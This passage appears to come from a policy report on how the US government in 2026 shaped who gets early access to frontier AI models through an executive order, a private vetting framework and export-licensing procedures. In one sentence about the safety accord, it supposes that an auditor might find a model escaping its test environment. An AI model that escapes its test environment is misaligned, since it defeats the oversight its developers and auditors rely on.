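The legal uncertainty still helped the government. When asked in July how the government could compel the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary programme, Kessler pointed to the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread and said developers were now aware of them, according to S&P Global. A developer that receives a similar letter will make the same calculation as Anthropic, because talks might restore its product in weeks while a lawsuit might take years. If developers keep settling, the courts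 may never rule on whether the threat has a legal basis.

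## The White House list of trusted partners

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department sent its first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials a milder way to influence who uses the strongest models. The order relies on developers to volunteer. It deals with early users in one short sub-clause, and officials privately wrote the rules for carrying it out.

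### What Trump signed

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which covers frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do the work. They had to consult other bodies, including Commerce.

Under section 3(a), the agencies must build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and set the threshold above which a model counts as covered. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. It is unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model, though Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* interprets the phrase to include rulings on each model. Officials may share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm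 Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the secrecy of the process may let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice.

Under Section 3(b), developers may ask whether a model in development is covered. They may also let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", and may "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access.

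The word "other" suggests that Trump counted the government itself as a trusted partner. The 30 days run only until the partners get the model, though many press reports described them as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so, as the Just Security essay points out, a developer and the government could agree never to release it more widely. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but Trump dropped it over worries that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

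The order doesn't define a trusted partner or, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted, set criteria for choosing one. It gives two purposes for early access, to "promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Almost any technology company could claim to serve the first. Section 2(c) is a more useful clue. In it, Trump told CISA to help get covered models, "where appropriate", to state and local authorities and to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A rural hospital could cite that clause to CISA, but "where appropriate" leaves the decision with officials. The order also has no rule for cases where the developer wants a partner and the government doesn't.

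Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 shall be construed to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because an agency with its own statutory powers needs no authorisation from section 3, and section 5(a) preserves those powers. So Commerce did not contradict the order when it used export law against Anthropic on 12 June.

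Finally, under section 5(c), the order creates no "right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone can enforce against the government. This clause is routine in executive orders and is no sign of bad faith. It still matters here because the lecturer in *Roth* had no claim to a job that no rule had promised him, and the clause stops applicants from treating the order as such a rule. A detailed framework from the agencies might have given applicants something firmer to rely on, so officials who wanted to avoid lawsuits had a reason not to publish one.

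### The GPT-5.6 preview

The first big test came on Friday 26 June, before the framework existed, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and limited it to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the ...". Commerce let a list of named organisations back onto Mythos 5 the same day. OpenAI said the government had requested the limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his post about it with "Bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements.

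It is hard to establish how many customers were in that group and who approved them. OpenAI's phrase "shared with the government" could mean that the company chose the partners and sent officials the names. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, instead described them as a limited number of entities vetted by the federal government, which would mean OpenAI needed permission. An excluded customer would need to know which account was true to complain to the right people. OpenAI also said in its announcement that it did not want such a process to be the "long-term default".

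David Sacks objected more bluntly. Two weeks after giving the fullest public defense of the order against Anthropic, he wrote that Trump had been right to bet on innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). His two positions are compatible if he saw Fable as a specific problem that needed fixing and the handling of GPT-5.6 as the start of a regular practice.

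On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The preview had lasted 12 days. Anthropic and the administration were continuing Project Glasswing, although Commerce had lifted its controls on 30 June. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration was blocking allied countries from the most powerful models. For Mythos, at least, the government still had a part in choosing users after the export order ended.

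### Gold Eagle

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, which appears to be the cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump asked for in section 2(d) of the order. Under that section, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that they are real, and helps distribute patches. Its listed tasks do not include choosing who may use a model.

According to a person familiar with the matter, Gold Eagle has taken on the job of approving partners anyway. Quartz (2026), summarising CNBC's report, described it as a central body whose approval companies would need before including partners in any model launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* concluded that the government had gained control of distribution through a programme it insists is optional.

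The evidence that officials were choosing users is thinner than the headlines suggest. CNBC had two sources for that general claim and apparently only one for Gold Eagle's part in it, all of them anonymous. The White House official who replied that participation was voluntary was also anonymous. The claim is still believable because a few weeks earlier Commerce had publicly attached a list of approved organisations to a letter about Mythos 5. After choosing users by formal order, the administration could easily have continued to do so by phone.

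A clearinghouse might also be a sensible place for the job, because the people who know which software has many vulnerabilities also know which companies need a strong model to fix it. But Gold Eagle depends on cooperation from the AI industry, and some of the companies it works with may also be competing for early access.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies' 60 days ran out at the start of August. On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August officials went through the finished version with industry staff. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present.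 She reports that the attendees agreed to the arrangement, and a source told her that only a handful of companies took part.

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the government's 30 days, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employee access is limited. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees, which would restrict a company's use of its own model before release. Several officials share the review, and no single office runs it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

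The order Trump signed covers models whose hacking ability passes a threshold. The reported framework is broader in that any national security risk might qualify a model, but narrower in that the model must also be closed. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exemption for open models, which anyone can download and run. A bank refused early access to a closed model could still download a Chinese open one, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which had just matched or beaten Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. This reduces the harm of being left out, but it also makes it harder to explain what leaving the bank out achieves.

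The leaks reveal least about how the White House would choose partners. Axios' sources did not say which organisations would qualify, or whether foreign governments could. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three sources who said the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and that only participating companies would get the details.

The government's stated reason for not publishing the framework had little to do with security. Trump's order classifies the benchmark, but not the framework. Asked about that, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is an odd thing to say about rules that outsiders might want to comply with, though it may be true of internal memos. The Federal Register published Trump's own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and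 Security* (2026), three days after he signed it.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some passages, but not the standards, requirements, structure and operating details. A day later, CBS News reported that the framework was still unreleased. That month, The Information described companies seeking trusted-partner status when no one outside the administration knew how it worked. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the open questions, including which models it covers and who has seen it.

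### Gemini 4 Carbon and the Accord

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave it first to a subset of cyber defenders. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) describes this group as cybersecurity companies. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google planned to widen access through its Fairwind Program and said that it was taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release testing. Google promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" and announced the general release on 10 November, 13 days after the first announcement (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

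Google had no public quarrel with the government, and nobody reported that officials had asked it to hold Carbon back. In July it had also restricted a smaller hacking model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners on its own initiative. Carbon's limited release may therefore reflect the government's system running smoothly, or Google may have limited it anyway. An outsider can't tell which without knowing who picked the defenders.

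Google's scheme is also a useful comparison because it is publicly documented. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* accepts applications, and Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may give access only to internal security teams, must track each employee's use, and may not share or resell it. The programme has more than 650 partners worldwide, and Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* displays some of their logos, so naming partners is evidently not always too dangerous.

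TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted in July that Google had published no criteria for selecting who gets access to that model. Google promises a response only to "eligible partners who meet our criteria", so rejected applicants may not hear back. As a private company, however, Google isn't bound by the Due Process Clause.

Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on a model during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. None of them concerns who may use a model. The Accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called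 it morally binding.

The White House task force on AI then set deadlines. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the group, and *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it had adopted a charter in October. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed that each company would have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, with no penalty for missing the deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor hired on these terms might discover that a model escapes its test environment,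 but nobody would be responsible for finding out why a hospital didn't get early access.

Trump posted the full signed Accord online. It covers how the companies will police themselves, but the rules for how the government helps pick their customers stayed private.

### What "voluntary" means after June

A programme is voluntary if people can decline without the organiser punishing them. By that test, it was doubtful from the start that the framework was voluntary. In May, before Trump signed anything, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that leading companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". They saw such a step on 12 June, when Anthropic declined a request to withdraw Fable and received an export order within hours. Two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and it agreed.

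On 16 June, between the two events, the Brennan Center wrote that a developer can in principle release its model if the 30 days run out while officials still have concerns, but that it knows it may face legal and financial retaliation. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications.

This doesn't prove that every developer took part against its will. OpenAI had been asking for a government role. One of its executives told Politico, in a remark that the Just Security essay quotes, that no single lab should be making such decisions "unilaterally", and Altman publicly endorsed the order when it came out. In June, OpenAI seems to have wanted government testing, disliked the government holding back its launch, and gone along with both because the alternative was worse. Courts have tests for when official pressure becomes coercion, but no developer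 has asked a judge to apply them to the framework.

Developers seem to have no legal duty to take part but good reason to fear not doing so. They are formally freer than licence holders, because they can lawfully release a model without the government's approval until the Commerce Department tells them otherwise by letter. But they have less procedural protection, since a company that needs a licence usually has a statute to consult, an application form, a deadline for the decision and somebody to appeal to.

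Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warned that the government may also ask would-be partners in this "voluntary" arrangement to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. A security company might gladly accept those terms, but a newspaper or civil-liberties group with its own servers to defend might not, and it can't find out the terms before it asks to become a partner.

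### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has in effect built a licensing system, because officials set the standard that models must meet, help decide who gets them early, and influence when the public gets them. Congress passed no law for any of this. Conner wrote both this article and the October essay on open questions, so they represent one person's view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar criticism from the right, telling Fortune that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

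The Brennan Center instead objects that Congress hasn't passed a law creating an independent authority to test models and possibly license them. Despite its libertarian views, the Cato Institute was fairly relaxed about the order at first. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, one of its analysts called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction".

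The licensing description fits GPT-5.6 best, since the developer wanted a general launch, the government asked it to wait, and the launch followed the government's go-ahead. It fits Carbon less well, because Google may have wanted a limited release. The description also needs qualifying because officials have a threshold for deciding which models are covered, but outsiders have seen no test for when they will agree to a release.

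The lack of a statute may explain some of the secrecy. The Just Security essay argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory system with no law behind it, so the scheme is legally safe only while it remains voluntary. If so, officials have a strong incentive never to put a refusal in writing, because it would be excellent evidence of a licensing system.

The arrangement has a stronger case than its critics allow. If a model can find security flaws in hospital software, it makes sense for hospitals and their suppliers to have it before criminals do, and someone has to choose who gets access first. The government has intelligence about who may be working for China, and Anthropic apparently lacked that intelligence when it admitted a telecoms firm that officials distrusted. A developer choosing alone may also favour its biggest customers over the rural hospitals that Trump named in section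 2(c).

This is a good argument for a government role, and it also gives criteria for choosing partners: whether an organisation runs critical infrastructure or maintains software that many others depend on, whether it has a security team able to use the model, and whether it can keep the model away from outsiders. Google publishes something close to the last two. Publishing these criteria would not help an attacker.

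Supporters can also argue that appeals would take too long. GPT-5.6 was limited for 12 days and Carbon for 13, and no ordinary appeal would finish in that time. This is a real difficulty for decisions made during a launch, but officials could decide which organisations qualify in the months between launches, and the same organisations would presumably want the next model too.

Mistaken refusals matter even when the head start is short. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each day of delay costs a wrongly refused organisation $10,000 in security work, and that giving notice, reasons and a chance to reply cuts mistaken refusals from 25% to 10% at a cost of $5,000 per refusal. Over a 12-day head start, each mistake costs $120,000, so the safeguard saves an average of $18,000 per refusal. It would pay for itself with any head start longer than about three and a third days. An organisation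 that misses six such launches in a year also spends 72 days behind its better-connected rivals.

The possible favouritism worries critics more than the delay does. Conner gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the example is forceful because no outsider could check. If officials had been fair, publishing the list and the criteria would be the easiest way to prove it.

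Smaller developers have a related complaint. Most were not in the briefing room, and some fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models to open ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) made the same point about secrecy in September. The exemption for open models complicates this complaint, because it also spares their developers a month of waiting and some meetings with the NSA. Nolan found that even companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit one if they wanted to. Publishing the rules might reduce their objections.

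### Refused, or never answered

As far as the public record shows, a community bank that wants to use the next restricted model to check its payment systems has almost none of the four safeguards.

A community bank that wants to be on the list has no published criteria to follow. It can cite the purposes in section 3(b) and the mention of community banks in section 2(c), which a games company could not. But it can't tell whether officials care about its size, its foreign shareholders, its security certificates or its chairman's politics. A&O Shearman advised companies to engage "proactively" with the agencies, which is sensible but easier for a bank with a Washington office.

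The bank has no right to notice either. The order doesn't provide an application form, set a deadline or require officials to reply. Officials might turn the bank down even if it never applied, by leaving it off a list that a developer sent them. If the bank does write to someone and hears nothing, it can't know whether it has been refused, is still being considered, or hasn't had its message read. Silence is arguably worse than refusal, because a refused bank can stop waiting and buy something else. The unpublished framework may contain a deadline, but the bank can't hold officials to it without having seen it.

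Nobody has to give the bank reasons, and because the developer and the government choose partners jointly, it is unclear who would. The developer can say that the government objected, and officials can say that the developer chose its own customers, as the White House in effect said in July. Both could be telling the truth about different partners. In June, by contrast, Anthropic knew that its problem was with the Commerce Department.

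No agency has announced a way to appeal. In court, the clause in section 5(c) would leave the bank to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act or the Constitution. The Act applies in principle to the Treasury and CISA, and a judge reviewing a refusal under it could ask for the reasons and the evidence. But the bank would first have to show that an agency had made a decision. The government's lawyers would answer that a private company had declined to sell a product under a voluntary programme, and the bank would have no letter to prove otherwise.

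## Ordinary export licences

An exporter who needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has most of the procedural protections that a would-be trusted partner lacks. BIS publishes a list of what it controls, its officials have a timetable, and they write to the exporter to explain an intended refusal before making it. But the exporter usually can't challenge a refusal in court.

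According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), American companies have needed a licence to sell AI servers to Malaysian-owned data centres since 19 November 2026. BIS extended its chip controls to Malaysia and four other countries on that date, citing the risk of diversion.

### Finding out whether a sale needs a licence

The company starts with the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item a five-character code and a technical description. The code for computers built around advanced AI chips is 4A090. A company that can't tell which code fits can ask BIS for a classification. Under BIS's *Part 748*, it sends the specifications and a suggested classification for up to six items at a time. BIS's *Part 750* requires BIS to reply within 14 days.

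The company can also ask for an advisory opinion on whether a particular sale needs a licence and whether BIS would be likely to grant one. BIS has 30 days to answer, and an encouraging opinion doesn't oblige it to grant the licence later.

Exporters rely on these opinions anyway. Cloud companies depended for 17 years on the 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not an export. In November 2026 BIS narrowed that position by requiring a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, notes that BIS published this change as a rule and invited comments for 60 days. Data centres already serving such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence, whereas Anthropic's customers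 got no warning in June.

### The 90-day limit

The exporter files online. Only someone in the United States may apply for a licence to export from there, so the Malaysian buyer would need an American agent. BIS considers the goods, their intended use, the reliability of everyone involved and any intelligence about them.

President Bill Clinton set the timetable for deciding licence applications in Executive Order 12981 (1995), and BIS wrote it into its regulations. After an initial check, BIS may refer an application to the State, Defense and Energy departments. A department that wants to refuse the licence must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. If it hasn't done so within 30 days, officials treat it as having no objection. If the departments disagree, any that is overruled can appeal to a higher body.

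| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Departments recommend approval or refusal | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that disagrees goes to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 | 58 |
| That committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting department goes to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 | 74 |
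| The board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting department appeals to the President | 5 | 90 |

Officials must decide the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, the combined length of the stages. The exporter can speak in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but only departments can take a case to a higher level.

An application can take much longer than 90 days without breaking the rule, because the count pauses while the exporter answers questions, while officials check on the buyer abroad, and while another government considers giving assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. A department that doesn't respond loses its chance to object, but if BIS hasn't decided when the 90 days end, the application is neither approved nor denied automatically.

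### The intent-to-deny letter and the appeal

If BIS intends to refuse the Malaysian sale, it must write to the exporter within five days of deciding. Under section 750.6, BIS must include:

- the intended refusal;
- its basis in statute and regulation;
- the specific considerations behind it, as far as national security and foreign policy allow;
- any changes to the application that would lead BIS to reconsider;
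- the name of an official who can discuss it;
- how to appeal.

The fourth item may be the most useful to an exporter, who learns from it what changes might lead BIS to reconsider, such as selling fewer servers or having the data centre agree to turn away certain customers. The third item has an exception for security, so an exporter whose buyer worries the intelligence agencies may learn little about why it was refused. But officials can't use that exception to leave out the legal basis or the name of a contact.

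The exporter has 20 days to respond to BIS's letter. Unless BIS tells the exporter within 45 days of the letter that it has reversed its decision, the refusal becomes final without further notice. The exporter then has 45 days to appeal.

An exporter who is refused a licence can appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS and is therefore senior to the staff who refused the licence but not independent of the agency. Under BIS's *Part 756*, the exporter sends a written statement and may ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary can decline. The refusal normally stays in force during the appeal. The Under Secretary or a delegate must give a written decision with reasons, but only "within a reasonable time", and the decision is final.

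"Any person directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action can appeal it. BIS excludes challenges to its regulations and to its decisions on requests to leave the Entity List, but not challenges to letters sent to individual companies. So Anthropic could arguably have appealed in June, but it would have been asking the Under Secretary to overrule a letter signed by his boss.

### Why courts rarely review a refusal

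The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS can therefore issue rules without first asking for public comment, and a judge can't review a licence refusal under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

If BIS confused the Malaysian buyer with a similarly named firm under sanctions, as in the earlier example of the water company, the exporter could point out the mistake in its 20-day reply and again on appeal. If the Under Secretary rejected the appeal, the exporter would be left with constitutional claims, because an ultra vires claim would help it no more than it would help the water company. A due process claim would probably fail for lack of a protected interest, because in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about a tea importer, the US Supreme Court said that no one has a vested right to trade with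 foreign countries. A company would have a better claim, under the First Amendment, if it had evidence that officials had refused it a licence for criticising the President. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that courts will generally uphold the agency's export decisions, and that policymakers deliberately drafted the 2018 Act broadly.

Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act since 1949. The usual justification is that the controls are instruments of foreign policy, and that judges are badly placed to assess whether a machine tool would help a foreign army. The government also has reason to act quickly, because public notice of a proposed ban can let foreign buyers stock up before it starts.

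Both reasons are sound for some decisions. The stockpiling argument justifies skipping public comment on new restrictions, but BIS also skips it when relaxing restrictions, which gives buyers no reason to stockpile. In January 2026, for example, it relied on section 4821 to issue a rule, effective immediately, that made it easier to sell some chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The foreign-policy argument also doesn't explain why judges should be unable to correct a confusion of names.

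BIS also keeps information about licence applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary approves its release. This protects exporters' trade secrets, but it also prevents a company from finding out whether BIS licensed a rival's identical sale, which would be the most natural evidence of favouritism.

### How well officials keep to the timetable

Exporters have no ordinary way to enforce the timetable in court, so they depend on officials to keep to it. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications had stalled at BIS. A year later, many members of the US-China Business Council, a trade association, told its survey that they had faced long delays in getting licences to sell to China. Of the firms affected, 82% said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order, according to *America's China Licensing Regime Now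 Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026). The respondents have an interest in saying so, and companies with complaints are more likely to answer the survey. But if their answers are even roughly right, some delays lose American firms sales without keeping comparable goods out of China.

An exporter whose licence application is still under review has no decision to appeal and no stated reasons to respond to. An official who doubts a buyer but can't justify a refusal can ask more questions, which pauses the time limit for a decision until the exporter answers.

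Licensing results are rarely public. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026), BIS received applications covering about 3.4 million AI chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, and approved about 880,000, or 26%. BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest. Some applications may still have been pending, and exporters may ask for more chips than they expect to sell.

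Advice from BIS may also have become harder to get. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that Commerce is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. This probably hurts small exporters most, since they are the least able to pay lawyers for advice that BIS no longer gives. In June, senators from both parties proposed a law to reform how BIS administers licences, partly by forming technical advisory committees (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*).

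### The letters to Nvidia

BIS can use an is-informed letter, like the one Anthropic received, to require a licence for a product that a company could otherwise export without one under the published list. The chip designer Nvidia has received several of these letters.

In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its two most powerful AI chips to China. In October BIS published a rule that applied to comparable chips from any company. A letter used this way is a stopgap until officials can write a rule that also covers the company's rivals.

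The 2025 letter was harder on Nvidia, which had designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that stayed within the limits BIS had published. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, because someone might use it in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia lost the Chinese market for the chip and warned investors to expect up to $5.5 billion in charges for stock and commitments it could no longer use.

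Officials can reasonably defend the use of letters. Any published limit encourages companies to build products that fall just under it, and the limit is ineffective if several weaker chips can do the work of a stronger one. A letter closes the gap at once, but exporters can no longer rely on the list alone to know what needs a licence. HSF Kramer expects the growing use of letters to make the requirements more volatile.

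The H20 case supports this. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences after all. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS stopped presuming refusal for sales of the much stronger H200 to China and began reviewing them case by case. Among other published conditions, the exporter must show that American customers won't wait longer for their chips, keep its shipments to China to at most half of what it ships to American users, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. The buyer must screen people who use the chips remotely. Unlike the letter, these conditions let an exporter plan, although BIS may still refuse an application that meets them all.

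A company that receives a letter can still apply for a licence and get the same 90-day limit and intent-to-deny letter. That route was usable for Nvidia, which sells hardware to identifiable buyers, but much less useful for Anthropic, which couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

### Approving a customer in advance

Licensing each sale separately is wasteful when the same customer keeps buying. In the Validated End User programme, BIS vets a customer once and publishes its name, and exporters can then ship it agreed goods without individual licences. BIS set the programme up for customers in China and India and extended it in October 2024 to data centres in other countries. BIS told exporters that the vetting would replace multiple licences, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm.

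Validated end-user status resembles the trusted-partner list more closely than ordinary licensing does, because officials judge an organisation rather than a shipment. The customer can submit its own application, and BIS says it will resolve requests within 30 days. The published factors include the customer's record of appropriate use, compliance with export controls, ability to prevent misuse and diversion, willingness to accept inspections, and relationships with American and foreign companies. A customer that is refused can still receive goods under ordinary licences. Approved customers accept continuing checks and reporting, and BIS can revoke their status in whole or in part.

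The criteria are loose, since officials may consider factors that aren't listed and BIS doesn't say how much weight each factor gets. An applicant knows what evidence to gather but can't predict the result. Still, a hospital that wanted early access to a restricted AI model would learn more from this list than from anything the White House has published about trusted partners.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

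In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the much more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted every country into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, 18 close allies faced almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could get no advanced chips, and most other countries faced caps. The rule also introduced the first controls on exporting the weights of powerful AI models, but exempted weights that anyone could already download.

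BIS exempted small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. A data-centre company that wanted more could apply for one of two kinds of trusted status.

A "universal" validated end user had to have its headquarters in an allied country and keep 75% of its AI computing power in allied countries. It could then build almost anywhere except in embargoed countries. A "national" validated end user could come from most other countries, but it needed separate approval for each country and could install only a set amount of computing power in each. At the White House's conversion rate, this limit started at about 40,000 advanced chips per company per country and rose to about 320,000 in 2027.

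Applicants for either status had to follow published guidelines, including standards for cybersecurity, physical security and the vetting of staff. For universal applicants, BIS committed to decide complete applications within 30 days and to require nothing beyond the guidelines. That removed most of the room for favouritism, because an applicant that met the guidelines could use them to challenge a refusal, at least in an appeal to the Under Secretary. National applicants had less protection, because BIS could add requirements depending on the country.

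Seven Republican senators argued that the rule placed "burdensome constraints" on American companies and would drive other countries towards cheap Chinese chips. Foreign governments also protested, and the new leadership at BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right aim, and Lisa Su, the head of the chip company AMD, welcomed the rule's withdrawal, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

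Most of these objections concern the policy rather than the procedure, since a government could cap exports more generously and still publish its criteria. The complaint about complexity does count against the procedure, because specific criteria for many kinds of applicant make the rules long, and a large cloud company can more easily afford to study them than a small one. Basing trust on nationality is also crude. Poland, a NATO member, was not among the 18 allies, so a Polish company with excellent security could not become a universal user, while a careless company in one of the 18 could at least apply. BIS could answer that a company's security depends partly on its government, which may be unable to stop smuggling or may demand access to the chips.

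On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not repeal the rule. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March. In May 2026, the regulations still contained the old rule's application instructions and table of quarterly chip allowances.

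The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce's blanket promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that its press release merely announced the start of a repeal, and the auditors agreed that the repeal wasn't final. Exporters were also confused. At the end of May, BIS had to issue guidance that an older licence requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

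BIS repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after abandoning it. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it. The repeal also removed the control on model weights. That control had applied only to weights sent abroad, so Anthropic could not have used it to determine whether foreigners could use Fable online. But it included a published test, and a developer could ask BIS to confirm within 14 days that its model fell below the threshold. The Commerce Control List now has no entry written for model weights.

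## The Entity List and how companies get off it

Whereas an ordinary licence application is about one sale, the Entity List names foreign companies and people that BIS considers a danger. Anyone who wants to send them American goods needs a licence, which officials usually refuse. Listing a company is much like removing an organisation from a register of trusted users, except that BIS has published rules for adding names to the list and removing them.

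### How a name gets on

The End-User Review Committee decides who is on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and the other members are the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal unless all members agree to wait. Adding a name takes a majority vote. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the higher committees that settle licence disputes, and finally to the President.

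Under section 744.11 of BIS's regulations, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has acted, or might well act, against American national security or foreign policy interests. BIS gives five examples:

- supporting terrorism;
- strengthening governments that sponsor terrorism;
- supplying conventional weapons in ways that harm American interests;
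- obstructing an end-use check, in which American officials confirm where exported goods went;
- behaving in a way that risks breaking the export rules.

Officials need facts to list a company, but the facts can be about almost anything that bears on foreign policy. The committee can even list a company because the company's own government keeps blocking end-use checks. BIS began treating human-rights abuses as a ground for listing in 2012, and the committee first listed companies for them in October 2019.

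BIS can't use this section to list an American person, and it gives foreign persons no warning before listing them. In *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017), it explained that a party warned in advance could stock up, set up aliases or change its address. Those are good reasons not to warn a party, but they don't explain why it should learn so little after it is listed.

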